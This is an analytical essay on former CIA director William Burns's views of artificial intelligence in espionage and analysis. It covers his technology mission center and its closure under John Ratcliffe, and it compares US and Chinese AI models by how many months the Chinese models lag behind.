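# William Burns on artificial intelligence and the CIA's Transnational and Technology Mission Center

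## Burns and the technology center he created

William J. Burns directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the US agency that specializes in recruiting human sources abroad, from March 2021 to January 2025. He was the first career diplomat to hold the job, according to *The Hon. William J. Burns*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry association. In 33 years as a diplomat, he rose to Deputy Secretary of State. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Bill Burns*, he was also ambassador to Jordan and Russia, and he ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, from 2015 to 2021.

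Technology was not Burns's field. In his first public speech as CIA director, he joked that his technical peak was getting the Roku remote to work. Even so, he called technology the main arena of competition with China, and he came to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) would change how the agency analyzes information and how it spies. In October 2021 he created the Transnational and Technology Mission Center (the technology center). His successor, John Ratcliffe, broke it up in October 2025 and gave its work to other offices.

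### Mission centers and directorates

The CIA has two kinds of large unit, directorates and mission centers. Directorates group staff by profession. The Directorate of Operations employs the operations officers who recruit and meet agents in secret, and the Directorate of Analysis employs the analysts who judge what information means for policymakers. In Burns's time, three other directorates covered science and technology, digital work, and support. A mission center borrows people from all five to work together on one region or problem.

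The arrangement dates from March 2015, when the director was John Brennan. Until then, an operations officer and an analyst who covered the same country usually worked in different offices for different bosses. Dilanian (2015), in *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul*, reported Brennan's complaint that for many parts of the world he could find no single person to hold accountable for the spying. Analysts and operations officers already worked together in a handful of centers, including the Counterterrorism Center, where they had done so for a decade. Brennan extended that model across the agency. Brennan (2015), in *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, put an assistant director in charge of each center, answerable for everything in its area. The directorate heads remained responsible for training and for the standards of each craft. The directorates became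 mainly "talent pools", a phrase that The Intercept (2015) took from the Washington Post.

People inside and outside the agency objected. An analyst who knows the officer who recruited a source may find it harder to say that the source is unreliable. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, told Dilanian he suspected that the reorganization reflected a common habit among senior managers of reorganizing to leave a personal mark. John McLaughlin, a former acting director who had advised Brennan, replied that in his experience, putting analysts and operators together had always made the product stronger.

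Burns supported Brennan's mission centers before taking office. In written answers to the Senate in 2021, reported by the columnist Walter Pincus, he credited the centers with faster collaboration on hard problems and said managers had to make sure the mixing of staff strengthened analysts' objectivity. His own reorganization kept the centers' design and changed the topics they covered.

### The reorganization of October 2021

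In the spring of 2021 Burns ordered reviews of how well placed the agency was on China, technology, people and partnerships. He announced the results on 7 October. In its press release, the CIA (2021) described two new mission centers. The China Mission Center would be the only one devoted to a single country, and the technology center would deal with global issues that matter to American competitiveness. The release lists four of these issues, which are new and emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health, but does not mention AI.

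The list is broader than the center's name suggests, and Burns emphasized different parts of it. In *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, a speech at Georgia Tech, Burns (2022) said he had created a new mission center "focused on technology". When a student asked about climate change later that morning, he said one of the new centers was meant to sharpen the agency's focus on transnational issues, especially climate change. He must have meant the same center, since the other new one was for China. His answer suggests that the center is more than the CIA's AI office.

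Burns also created the agency's first chief technology officer post, to advise him and draw up a long-term technology strategy. The post went in April 2022 to Nand Mulchandani, who had co-founded several Silicon Valley companies and been acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (Metis Strategy, *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security*, 2024). A Technology Fellows program would bring in outside experts for a year or two and give some CIA officers time in private industry. Patja, Priess and Rasser (2021), in *Martijn Rasser on CIA and Emerging Technology*, also mention a corporate board for technology issues. Burns wanted faster hiring as well. When he arrived, applicants waited more than 500 days to start work, and by the time of the Georgia Tech speech he had set a target of a 180-day median.

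CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* quotes Burns as wanting "smart adjustments" to Brennan's framework. Burns also folded the separate Iran and North Korea centers, which former director Mike Pompeo had set up, back into the regional centers for the Middle East and East Asia. Michael Morell, a former deputy director, told CBS News that Brennan had built the agency for "plug-and-play" centers that directors could swap as needs changed. Morell thought the technology center was the more important of the two new centers, because technology moved fastest and the agency had "a long way to go". In his view, the CIA had to understand foreign technology, use new technology in its own work, and protect itself from rivals' use of technology.

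### What the center did

At Georgia Tech, Burns gave the center two jobs. It was to openly seek relationships with technology companies, which was new for a secret service, and to collect and analyze foreign intelligence about technology. He combined the two because private firms were developing the largely civilian technologies that were now shifting power between states. The CIA had long studied other countries' weapons, but to learn where batteries or biotechnology were going, it had to talk to the people developing them.

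The fullest account of the center in practice comes from Sheetal Patel, who helped set it up and led it from January 2022. She had previously run the CIA's counterintelligence work, which protects the agency from foreign spies. In 2023, while still in the post, she told the podcast Tech'ed Up that her staff had asked people across the intelligence agencies and outside them which technologies would do most to shape global competition while having both civilian and military uses. They settled on six:

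- next-generation communications, meaning 5G and what follows it
- advanced computing, including quantum technology
- biotechnology
- financial technology
- advanced power, above all batteries
- microelectronics

Patel gave examples of the questions her staff worked on. They asked what would happen to the dollar's place in the financial system if China and other countries started to settle trade in digital currencies issued by their central banks. They also asked how investigators could trace terrorist money once it moved as cryptocurrency, and whether a foreign power building a port wanted to ship out minerals from a nearby mine. The center asked these questions early to avoid surprise. Patel mentioned the Chinese company Huawei, and the podcast's host recalled that American networks had installed its equipment and then had to remove it at great expense. Patel agreed that the center wanted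 to help the country avoid that kind of situation.

AI is not one of the six because, Patel explained, it "works across all of these areas" and would speed up every one of them. Her staff looked at how adversaries would use AI, but other units were responsible for bringing it into the CIA's own work. The Directorate of Digital Innovation had an Office of Artificial Intelligence, the Open Source Center was applying language models to open-source information (material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as websites and foreign media), and the Directorate of Analysis was trying out AI to test analysts' assumptions. A later biography, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Sheetal Patel*, names AI among the technologies she worked on at the center. The two accounts are compatible if the center worked on AI as part of its other areas but never had a department for it. Most of the CIA's use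 of AI ran through other units, so the fate of the center is a poor guide to the fate of AI at the agency.

Patel said the center did "everything from collection to analysis to technology", but for each task it looked for the "best athlete", the office anywhere in the agency that could do it best, and supported that office. In *Expert Q&A*, a second interview she gave after retiring, she said the center could offer companies the knowledge of the agency's energy and economics experts in return for their time. Those experts followed supply chains and oil markets, which firms care about. She found companies willing to talk, though they had shareholders and boards to consider, and few would want to advertise a relationship with the CIA.

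Little else about the center is public. In March 2023, Patel joined Mulchandani and two other senior officials on a panel at South by Southwest, the festival in Austin. The Star's *CIA goes to South by Southwest to look for technology* (2023) describes the session as an open call for experts in fields such as quantum computing and semiconductors to work with the agency or join it. Patel also gave a keynote at Vanderbilt University in 2024. The public record does not show how many people the center employed, what it spent, which companies it dealt with, or whether it spotted any development that the rest of the government had missed. Nearly everything known about the center comes from Burns, who created it, and Patel, who ran it. Their accounts are good evidence of its purpose but weak evidence of how well it worked.

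### How the center ended

The public learned of the closure about half a year after it happened. *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*, an April 2026 report by the cybersecurity news site The Record, is mainly about a different unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which carries out the CIA's hacking and studies foreign digital threats. That unit had been part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation since 2015, until Ratcliffe made it a mission center in October 2025. In the same reorganization, the agency folded the technology center's functions into "other offices performing similar work". The CIA told Congress but made no public announcement, possibly because the government was shut down at the time.

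The Record does not identify those other offices. It describes the technology center as a unit that looked for technologies the CIA could use to gather intelligence. That description is narrower than Burns's and Patel's and omits the study of foreign technology. Patel had said in her second interview, which The Cipher Brief's *Inside CIA's Mission to Maximize Technology* (2025) dates to 30 April 2025, that there would be "some evolutions" to the center, and that this was fine as long as the agency kept its focus on emerging technologies.

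### What Ratcliffe built instead

Ratcliffe's changes mostly concern how the agency buys technology. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced an acquisition framework with one central process for vetting vendors and a faster way to authorize software for its systems. Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, said the same day that the agency was entering partnerships in AI, biotechnology, financial technology and microchips, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026). Three of these fields were also on Patel's list.

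In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a speech of 30 June, Ratcliffe (2026) said that before he took over, the agency needed up to 24 months on average to acquire a new technology for agency-wide use, then at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the whole process often took three years or more. The goal is now to finish most acquisitions within six months. He reported nearly 400 acquisitions "in just 6 months", which he said would once have taken several years.

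The agency may well be buying faster, but these public figures don't establish by how much. Six months is a goal, which Ratcliffe's prepared text describes the agency as still "moving towards." The 400 is a count of purchases, and he did not say how long the typical one took, how large it was, or how many the agency had made in a comparable half-year under Burns. The dates are also imprecise. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* attributes the 400 to the months since the framework began, but the CIA had announced the framework less than five months before the speech.

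Ratcliffe also set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, and he turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into the Directorate of Mission Systems. The renamed directorate no longer does open-source work, and its offensive hacking moved to the new cyber mission center. It still handles cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure, and it is now trying to standardize the agency's data so that officers can search and combine them.

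One of the two jobs Burns gave the technology center, working with companies, has clearly continued. Companies have an office to contact and a faster way to sell to the CIA. The other job was to analyze subjects such as climate change, global health and China's progress in batteries for the president. Neither Ratcliffe's speech nor The Record's reporting indicates who now leads that analysis.

### One center or many offices

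No one involved has publicly argued the question in full. Ratcliffe did not mention the technology center in his June speech, and Burns did not rebut the alternatives in his announcement. The arguments on each side have to be inferred from what people said about related matters.

The best argument for a separate center is the one Brennan made in 2015, that no one is accountable for a problem unless someone is put in charge of it. Morell's point strengthens it, because if the agency is behind in a subject, its existing offices have already neglected it. A separate center also has higher rank. Former officials who spoke to The Record about the cyber center's promotion said the status brings more money and more of a place "at the table". The cyber center's head now reports directly to the director, and its work gets priority for staff and resources. The technology center presumably had these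 advantages too and lost them.

The case for spreading the work rests partly on inference. The Record reported that other offices were doing similar work, which implies duplication, but no official has given that as the reason. Ratcliffe came closest to stating a general reason when he called for technology to be an "embedded" part of the work in "every mission and location" and said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with handling agents. If every office is responsible for technology, a separate center can give the others an excuse to neglect it. Patel's account lends this view some support, since she would not confine AI to one box and her center gave tasks to whichever office was best at them.

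Ratcliffe also admitted to the companies in his audience that the CIA had not always coordinated its approaches to them very well, which counts against the center more directly. Burns had set up the technology center partly to coordinate the agency's dealings with the private sector, and Patel said in her second interview that her staff had the task of "synchronizing" them. If outreach was still poorly coordinated in 2025, the center had not finished that job. Ratcliffe's remark should carry somewhat less weight because he was a successor describing the years before he arrived, and he may have had older habits in mind.

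Ratcliffe's closure of the center is hard to read as a rejection of mission centers, because he made the cyber unit a mission center in the same month. His corporate office also relies on a single owner. He and Burns seem to agree that a priority needs somebody in charge. They differ on whether technology is one priority or part of all the others, and the center's coverage of semiconductors, oil markets and epidemics always left room for the second view.

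Some evidence could settle parts of this. The acquisition framework measures the time from when the CIA defines a need to when it has authority to operate the tool. Median figures for that interval before and after 2026, checked by the agency's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, would show whether the new system is faster than the old one. Companies that dealt with the CIA under both directors could say whether one office now represents it. On foreign technology, it would help to know how many analysts still work on it full time and who assigns their work. The CIA has published none of these numbers, but Congress can ask for them.

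## Burns's view of AI in espionage

Burns gave AI only a few sentences in each of his main speeches and articles as director, but together they make a consistent argument. Cameras, phones and stored data have made it dangerous for an officer to meet an agent. The large amount of data also helps the CIA if it has software to sort through it, and AI can do much of that sorting. Burns expected AI to change both spying and analysis, but he thought the agency would still need people to win over the few who know a foreign leader's plans and to tell the president what the information means.

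### The walk to Tech Square

At Georgia Tech in April 2022, Burns explained the surveillance problem to students with an example from their own morning. He described a student leaving the talk for a class near Tech Square and scrolling through Instagram the whole way, while a camera on a traffic light captures the student's face. Burns said none of this matters if the student is only going to class.

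He then asked the audience to imagine the same walk in a foreign country, where the walker is an officer on the way to a secret meeting with an agent who is risking her life to come. If the authorities catch them, both could go to jail, or worse. The officer may need the phone to communicate with her, but it tracks the officer's every move. There are probably close to a hundred cameras within a couple of blocks. The foreign government uses the data from all that scrolling to build a profile of the officer.

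Intelligence officers call this ubiquitous technical surveillance, meaning the constant tracking of people through cameras, phones and stored data.

A face at a crossing or the location of a phone means nothing by itself, but a security service that can match the face to the phone, and the phone to an online account, knows who stood on that corner and when. If it can do the same for the agent, it may notice that two people with no reason to know each other stopped in the same place. An investigator can also use stored data to retrace the walk months later, whereas a team of watchers on foot can only follow it as it happens.

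Burns did not explain how a foreign government would get the data from an American app, and his example fits best in a country whose government controls both the phone networks and the cameras. He also didn't mention AI in the example, though the threat depends on something like it, because no security service has enough staff to watch a hundred cameras around the clock and check each face by eye.

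### Using the same tools against rivals

At Georgia Tech, Burns said only that surveillance had made the CIA "fundamentally rethink" its operations. He gave more detail the next summer in England in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* (Burns, 2023), the annual lecture of the Ditchley Foundation, a foreign policy group. He said two technologies sometimes worked against his officers: rivals' mining of large data sets to expose patterns in the CIA's activities, and their massive camera networks. Both, he said, "can also be made to work for us, and against our rivals."

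Burns did not say how. One likely way is to search for patterns in the habits of foreign spies, who also carry phones and walk past cameras, much as they search for patterns in the habits of CIA officers. In the lecture, Burns gave one example of technology helping the agency reach people, though he was discussing the war in Ukraine. The CIA had posted a video on the messaging app Telegram to tell Russians how to contact it safely on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. Russians can make contact this way without having to walk past a camera. The video had 2.5 million views in its first week, but Burns did not say how many people got in touch.

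Burns's reply is a weaker answer than it sounds to the problem of officers walking through a foreign capital under camera surveillance. The local government runs those cameras, and the CIA's skill with data doesn't give it control of them. Burns could fairly claim that Chinese and Russian officers face similar trouble when they work abroad, and that an officer who knows what a rival's software looks for can plan around it.

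That last idea appeared in September 2024 in *Intelligence Partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, a *Financial Times* article that Burns wrote with Richard Moore, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6. Burns and Moore (2024) wrote that they were training AI to help protect and "red team" their own operations. To red team a plan is to play the enemy and attack it. For the walk, this could mean giving software the trail of data that an officer would leave and seeing whether it can pick out the secret meeting. If it can, a rival's software might too, and the officer needs another route or another way to communicate. Burns and Moore did not describe any such test, and said only that the purpose was to make sure that the services "can still stay secret when we need to."

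### Why the CIA would still need human sources

Burns was firm that new technology would not end human spying. At Ditchley he said there would always be secrets that the agency needed a human to collect, and secret operations that only a human could carry out. He gave a reason in *Spycraft and Statecraft* (Burns, 2024), published in *Foreign Affairs* the following January. He argued that in both China and Russia an autocrat makes the decisions within a small, closed circle of advisers, so these leaders' intentions matter more than ever and are harder to learn. He also rejected predictions that better technology, especially for intercepting communications, would make human spies irrelevant. In his view, it had instead "revolutionized their practice."

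Burns's argument that some secrets will always need a human source is about access. If Vladimir Putin has discussed a plan with three people and nobody has written it down, even much more capable AI could not find it in a database, and the CIA would need one of the three or someone close to them. The argument doesn't quite support "always", because it depends on careful leaders sharing such plans only in person and keeping them off phones and computers.

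Burns's trip to Moscow in November 2021, when President Biden sent him to warn Putin against invading Ukraine, illustrates both what he valued in meeting people face to face and how hard such impressions are to check. At Georgia Tech, five months after the trip, he recalled that Putin was leaning toward war but did not yet seem to have made an irreversible decision. In April 2024 he told an audience at the George W. Bush Presidential Center that he had come back and told the president he was convinced the Russians were going to invade, according to the transcript in Russia Matters' *CIA Director Burns on Ukraine* (2024). Both accounts can be true, since Putin could have leaned toward war strongly enough to convince Burns without having made a final decision. But the second account is firmer, and Burns gave it when the outcome was already known.

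### What AI would do for analysts

When Burns mentioned AI by name, he was usually referring to its use by analysts. At Georgia Tech, he described the agency's own use of AI in a single sentence, saying that the CIA's technical staff were developing algorithms and AI applications to "help us mine the avalanche of data all around us".

He went further at Ditchley, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, noting that newer models were already outperforming humans on graduate school entrance exams. He said that when the agency used AI properly, it could find patterns and trends "that the human mind can't" in huge amounts of open-source and secret material. That would free officers to do what they did best, providing reasoned judgments about what mattered most to policymakers.

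AI offers two benefits here, seeing more and reading faster, and after Ditchley Burns talked mainly about speed. In *Foreign Affairs* he wrote of tools to help digest the material "faster and more efficiently". He used "digest" again at the Bush Center and in his exit interview with NPR in January 2025. He did not mention patterns beyond human reach in any of the three.

The claim that AI can find patterns no person could see is bolder than the claim that it reads faster, and it raises a harder problem. An analyst who doubts a summary can check it against the documents, but has no simple way to retrace how the software found such a pattern, and so must decide whether to trust it. A false pattern could do real damage in espionage, where adversaries plant misleading information. Burns warned at Georgia Tech about fake video, audio and photographs, but he did not connect them to the question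 of when an analyst should believe the software.

At the Bush Center, Burns said AI would help analysts get through the material so that they could answer the "So what?" question for the president, meaning what the second- and third-order consequences of an event would be. He thought only human analysts could work out those consequences.

Suppose a country moves troops toward a border, and the CIA has thousands of local news reports and recorded calls about it. Software can translate the reports, transcribe the calls and put the most relevant ones first. Ewbank (2024), written by a former head of the agency's digital directorate, lists triage, translation and transcription among the jobs AI already does at the CIA, and gives a platform called OSIRIS as the most vivid example. The analyst then has to judge whether the troops are there to invade or to frighten, what the neighbors will do in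 either case, and which of these possibilities the president can still affect.

Burns concluded in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that "AI won't replace human analysts, but it is already empowering them." SecurityWeek, in an article about his chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, describes Burns's view slightly more broadly, as being that AI will augment humans and not replace them.

Burns gave the line little support beyond the "So what?" point. It may mean that a person will always make the final judgment, or that the CIA will still need about as many analysts as it has now. His reasoning applies only to the first reading. Many analysts spend a good part of their days reading and summarizing, especially early in their careers. If AI does most of that work, the agency could end up with fewer analysts even though a person still signs every assessment. Burns wrote about freeing officers'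 time but did not say whether the number of officers would change.

The prediction is also hard to reconcile with his remark at Ditchley that technological progress was "outstripping our expectations" time and again, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting what AI won't do. His claim about human sources is less vulnerable to such progress because it depends on who will talk to whom, whereas his claim about analysts depends on how well AI can reason about consequences, which was already improving quickly when he spoke.

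### From the Foreign Affairs essay to the Financial Times

*Spycraft and Statecraft* contains Burns's best-known written statement on AI and spying, but only a small part of it concerns AI. It opens with the history of American espionage, from the invisible ink of the Revolutionary War to the U-2 spy plane. Long sections cover Putin's war in Ukraine, Xi Jinping and Taiwan, and the Middle East after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Burns then discusses the CIA's spending on China, its partnerships with foreign intelligence services, and the strain on its workforce. He also discusses publishing selected secrets to undercut an adversary's story, as the Biden administration did before the invasion of Ukraine.

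Burns mentions AI by name about half a dozen times, sometimes only in a list with microchips and quantum computing. He discusses it in more depth in the introduction and in two paragraphs of a section called "Smarter spies", one on surveillance and one on analysts. The surveillance paragraph repeats the Ditchley argument almost word for word and adds facial recognition to the mention of cameras. It also mentions the technology center, though not by name, as "another new mission center" for building better partnerships with the private sector.

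Burns's accounts of AI changed most in how far along the work seemed to be. At Ditchley in July 2023, he said that AI "can" find patterns. In January 2024, he said that the CIA was developing new tools and that AI was "already empowering" its analysts. By September 2024, Burns and Moore wrote that they were "now using AI, including generative AI", the kind that produces text or images, to summarize, generate ideas and find key information. They were also training AI to test their own secrecy.

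Generating ideas is the surprising use on that list because it is part of the analysis itself, while the other uses prepare material for a person to analyse. An analyst who asks a chatbot for five reasons why troops might be near a border still chooses among them, but the chatbot has affected which explanations are considered, and an analyst in a hurry may not look for a sixth. Burns and Moore did not discuss this, and had little room to, since they gave AI only two sentences in an article otherwise about Ukraine, Russian sabotage in Europe, China and the Middle East. They also did not say how many officers used the tools or how often the tools made mistakes.

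Burns's other interviews and talks from 2024 on add little. At the Bush Center he said more plainly than before that operations officers needed AI too, so that they could work in cities where rival governments could mine data to track them and their agents. He told NPR that the CIA had to "revolutionize the practice of intelligence", including by having both analysts and operations officers make better use of AI and by using intelligence more creatively in diplomacy. After he left office, he looked back on his career in *U.S. Leadership in a Challenging World*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode (Miller and Burns, 2025). Carnegie's description of the episode mentions great power competition, climate change, nuclear proliferation and economic uncertainty, but not AI.

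### A misquoted line from Ditchley

Some press coverage of the Ditchley lecture gave AI a larger role than Burns did. He said that the CIA was going through "the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War", tradecraft being the methods spies use. Global Government Forum's *‘We have to do it faster and better than they do’* (2023) equated that transformation with harnessing AI. Potomac Officers Club's *CIA Director Urges US to Outpace China on Artificial Intelligence* made the similar but looser claim that Burns had described AI as transformative for spying.

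The line opens the passage on surveillance. In the next sentence Burns spoke of smart cities and ubiquitous technical surveillance, and then of officers trying to meet their sources under constant watch. He turned to AI three paragraphs later and used milder language, saying that it created "new opportunities for our analysts".

Global Government Forum also combined two of Burns's remarks, so that he appeared to say of the AI revolution that "we have to do it faster and better than they do". In the lecture, "it" referred to exploiting open-source information, which can be done with AI but also by hiring more people who read Mandarin.

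This misreading reverses Burns's point. He described a transformation that was still under way, and that surveillance was forcing on the CIA as foreign governments filled their cities with cameras. He presented AI as a chance to regain some ground, and at Ditchley he expected the gains to come mostly in analysts' work. The mistake is understandable because camera networks and data mining rely heavily on machine learning, and earlier in the lecture Burns had included AI, chips and quantum computing in a technological revolution that he called more profound than the industrial one.

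## Burns on competition with China in AI

Burns wanted the CIA to compete harder with China in technology, and he also thought rivals needed some shared rules for it. Summaries of his views often omit the call for rules, which takes up only a few lines of the Ditchley lecture. He differs most from his successor on the need for such rules.

### "A leader in AI" but not "ten feet tall"

At Georgia Tech in April 2022, Burns described China as the CIA's greatest challenge and the revolution in technology as the main arena for competing with it. He said China had been nowhere near a global leader in technology at the start of the century but was now "a leader in AI, 5G, drones, hypersonics, and web applications". He gave no evidence for AI in particular, and he was probably not thinking of chatbots, since ChatGPT was released seven months later. Calling China "a leader" is also a modest claim,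 because it would be true even if the United States were well ahead.

Later that morning, a student from Emory University asked how the United States could persuade countries in the Global South that it was a better partner than China or Russia. Burns replied that China was a formidable competitor but "not ten feet tall," and that he was optimistic about America's ability to compete in technology and in what it could offer struggling societies. He was talking about influence abroad, not estimating how good China's AI was.

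At Ditchley in July 2023, Burns said the contest mattered because leadership in technology had underpinned American prosperity and military strength and had helped the country set international rules and standards. He said China's leaders understood this as well as anyone and were "investing heavily in emerging technologies" as a central part of the rivalry. He did not say how much they were investing or how much of it went to AI.

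### The China Mission Center and its budget

Burns announced the China Mission Center, which coordinates work on China across the CIA, as part of the October 2021 reorganization. At Georgia Tech he said the CIA had established it in January 2022, but his *Foreign Affairs* essay dates it to 2021, presumably because he announced it that year.

Burns also told the students that the agency was adding overseas posts focused on China, much as it had with Soviet specialists during the Cold War, and that it aimed to double its Mandarin-speaking officers in the next few years. At Ditchley, he said the share of the CIA's budget supporting work on China had more than doubled in two years, and he repeated that figure in *Foreign Affairs* the following January. Both times he said the agency was hiring and training more Mandarin speakers but not whether their number had doubled, so it is unclear whether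 it reached the target.

These figures cover all of the CIA's work on China, including the country's leaders, army and plans for Taiwan. Some of the money and Mandarin speakers must have helped the agency follow Chinese AI, for example by reading technical papers or recruiting an engineer, but Burns did not say how much of either. He also did not give the starting share of the budget, so his description would fit a rise from 4 to 9 percent or from 20 to 45 percent.

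Burns liked to say that priorities "aren't real unless budgets follow them". By that standard China was a real priority for him, but people outside the government can't tell whether AI was, because he gave no figure for AI spending.

### The call for rules

At Ditchley, Burns called technology a main arena for competition and added that "some basic partnership is crucial to set rules of the road". The rules would help countries benefit from new technologies and limit the dangers. He did not name the partners, but he very likely meant rivals as well as allies, because he had just spoken of how often competition with China and Russia got in the way of cooperation on shared problems.

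His reason was that technology kept advancing faster than people expected and faster than their "capacity to govern" it. He said this was most evident in biotechnology, which could yield treatments and climate solutions but could be catastrophic if misused. Biotechnology supports his argument well because an engineered disease could spread to every country, including the one with the best laboratories. AI fits the argument to the extent that it creates similar dangers, such as helping a terrorist group make such a disease.

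Burns also said that decoupling from an economy like China's "would be foolish". He preferred to "de-risk" by finding more than one supplier for critical minerals and technologies, investing in industry, and protecting America's technological edge. He had also traveled to strengthen quiet intelligence channels with China, to prevent misunderstandings and accidental clashes, though he did not describe these as talks about AI.

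Burns did not say what the proposed rules would forbid or how anyone would check that a rival was following them. He had told the Georgia Tech students that Beijing had hacked at least 150 American companies in a few years to steal secrets, which is a reason to doubt any promise from Beijing that outsiders can't verify. The section on China in his *Foreign Affairs* essay repeats the advice to de-risk but omits the line about partnership.

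### "Infinite race" and "digital nuclear weapons"

Burns's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, objected to the usual way of describing the contest. In May 2024 he told the Hill & Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and officials in Washington, that "we have to stop using the word 'race'", according to The Washington Times (2024). A race has an end point and a gold medalist, he said, while this was an "infinite race" that would keep going. (He didn't quite manage to give up the word. Burns had written three months earlier that the CIA was "racing against its rivals".)

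Mulchandani said the agency was "all in" on AI and was building its own large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. If no lead is final, an agency should avoid tying itself to one product, and he told his teams not to "lock in early" because new developments would change everything two weeks later. The newspaper's account of his remarks does not include the argument that an endless contest might also give rivals a reason to agree on rules, since they will have to live with each other throughout it.

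Ratcliffe described higher stakes in his June 2026 speech at the Amazon Web Services summit. He said the nation that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future" and that the CIA had to master it better than America's adversaries. He had discussed the most advanced AI models with many of the president's security and economic advisers, and said it would not be misplaced to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". AFP used the comparison in its headline, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026).

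Ratcliffe did not call for agreed rules in his prepared text, though this does not mean he rejected them. He and Burns both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but Burns thought that safety would also require some rules that rivals accepted, whereas Ratcliffe spoke as if safety would come from being ahead. The difference may be partly due to their audiences, since Ratcliffe was speaking to companies that sell technology to the government and Burns to a foundation devoted to foreign policy.

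The nuclear comparison doesn't clearly favor Ratcliffe's side. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Washington later signed treaties with Moscow to limit both arsenals, which is closer to what Burns had in mind. But an agreement on AI would be harder to check, because nobody can count copies of an AI model the way each side could count the other's missile silos from space.

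The value of an American lead therefore depends on how long it lasts. Staying ahead offers a good deal of protection if China needs five years to match each American advance, but if it needs three months, the United States has little time to prepare for a rival with the same capabilities, and the case for rules is stronger.

### The gap in late 2026

By one current measure, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which the public can use only through the company that made them. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a closed model had scored as high on an index of AI progress. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's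 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. China therefore led the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

The 93-day lag applies only to the date it was measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Rankings also differ between indexes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index from the same testing firm when Moonshot unveiled it in October. Raschka's comparison covers only open models on the Chinese side, so a closed Chinese model could be closer to the frontier.

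Other measurements, most of them older, found a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated from data through December 2025 that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind.

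CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depended on the difference between the two. By this method DeepSeek's model was an estimated eight months behind, but it seemed only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI had fixed its own list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. In one of these, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two models were nearly level in mathematics.

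Something similar happened in July, when Moonshot introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models while costing 40 percent less. But Opus 4.8 had not been Anthropic's flagship since June, so even this ranking showed a short lag rather than a tie. Within a week, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

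Hacking matters more to a spy service than most of what these indexes measure, and the American lead appears to be longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model on hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Months are a more useful measure of the gap here than percentages because they show how long an American advantage lasts. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. By Raschka's scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 8 percent below the leader in December. Both percentages sound small, but their size depends on how the scale is built.

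Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months as its labs face export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, instead emphasized that China has dozens of strong developers, compared with three American companies at the frontier. If Gul is right, holding back one Chinese company would do little to slow the country.

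Burns's 2022 description remains largely accurate. China is a leader in AI, and in some respects the leader, since its best downloadable model outperforms any American downloadable model. China still trails the best American models by a few months, and by more in hacking. Such a short lead supports Mulchandani's point that no advantage is final. It also strengthens Burns's case for rules, although it doesn't make compliance any easier to check.

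### What the rankings leave out about spy services

These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and intelligence agencies may have their own systems. The rankings also don't show which models China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, uses.

A national lead in AI helps the CIA only if its officers can use the better models. Ratcliffe's six-month goal for most technology purchases is about twice as long as the lead Raschka measured. If the CIA takes six months to bring in the best American model, a Chinese intelligence service that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro today would then have a slightly better one. The comparison is rough, because the CIA may receive new versions faster under existing contracts, and Chinese services may also be slow to buy technology. But Ratcliffe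 said that purchases before his tenure often took three years or more, and at that pace the lead would have helped the agency very little.

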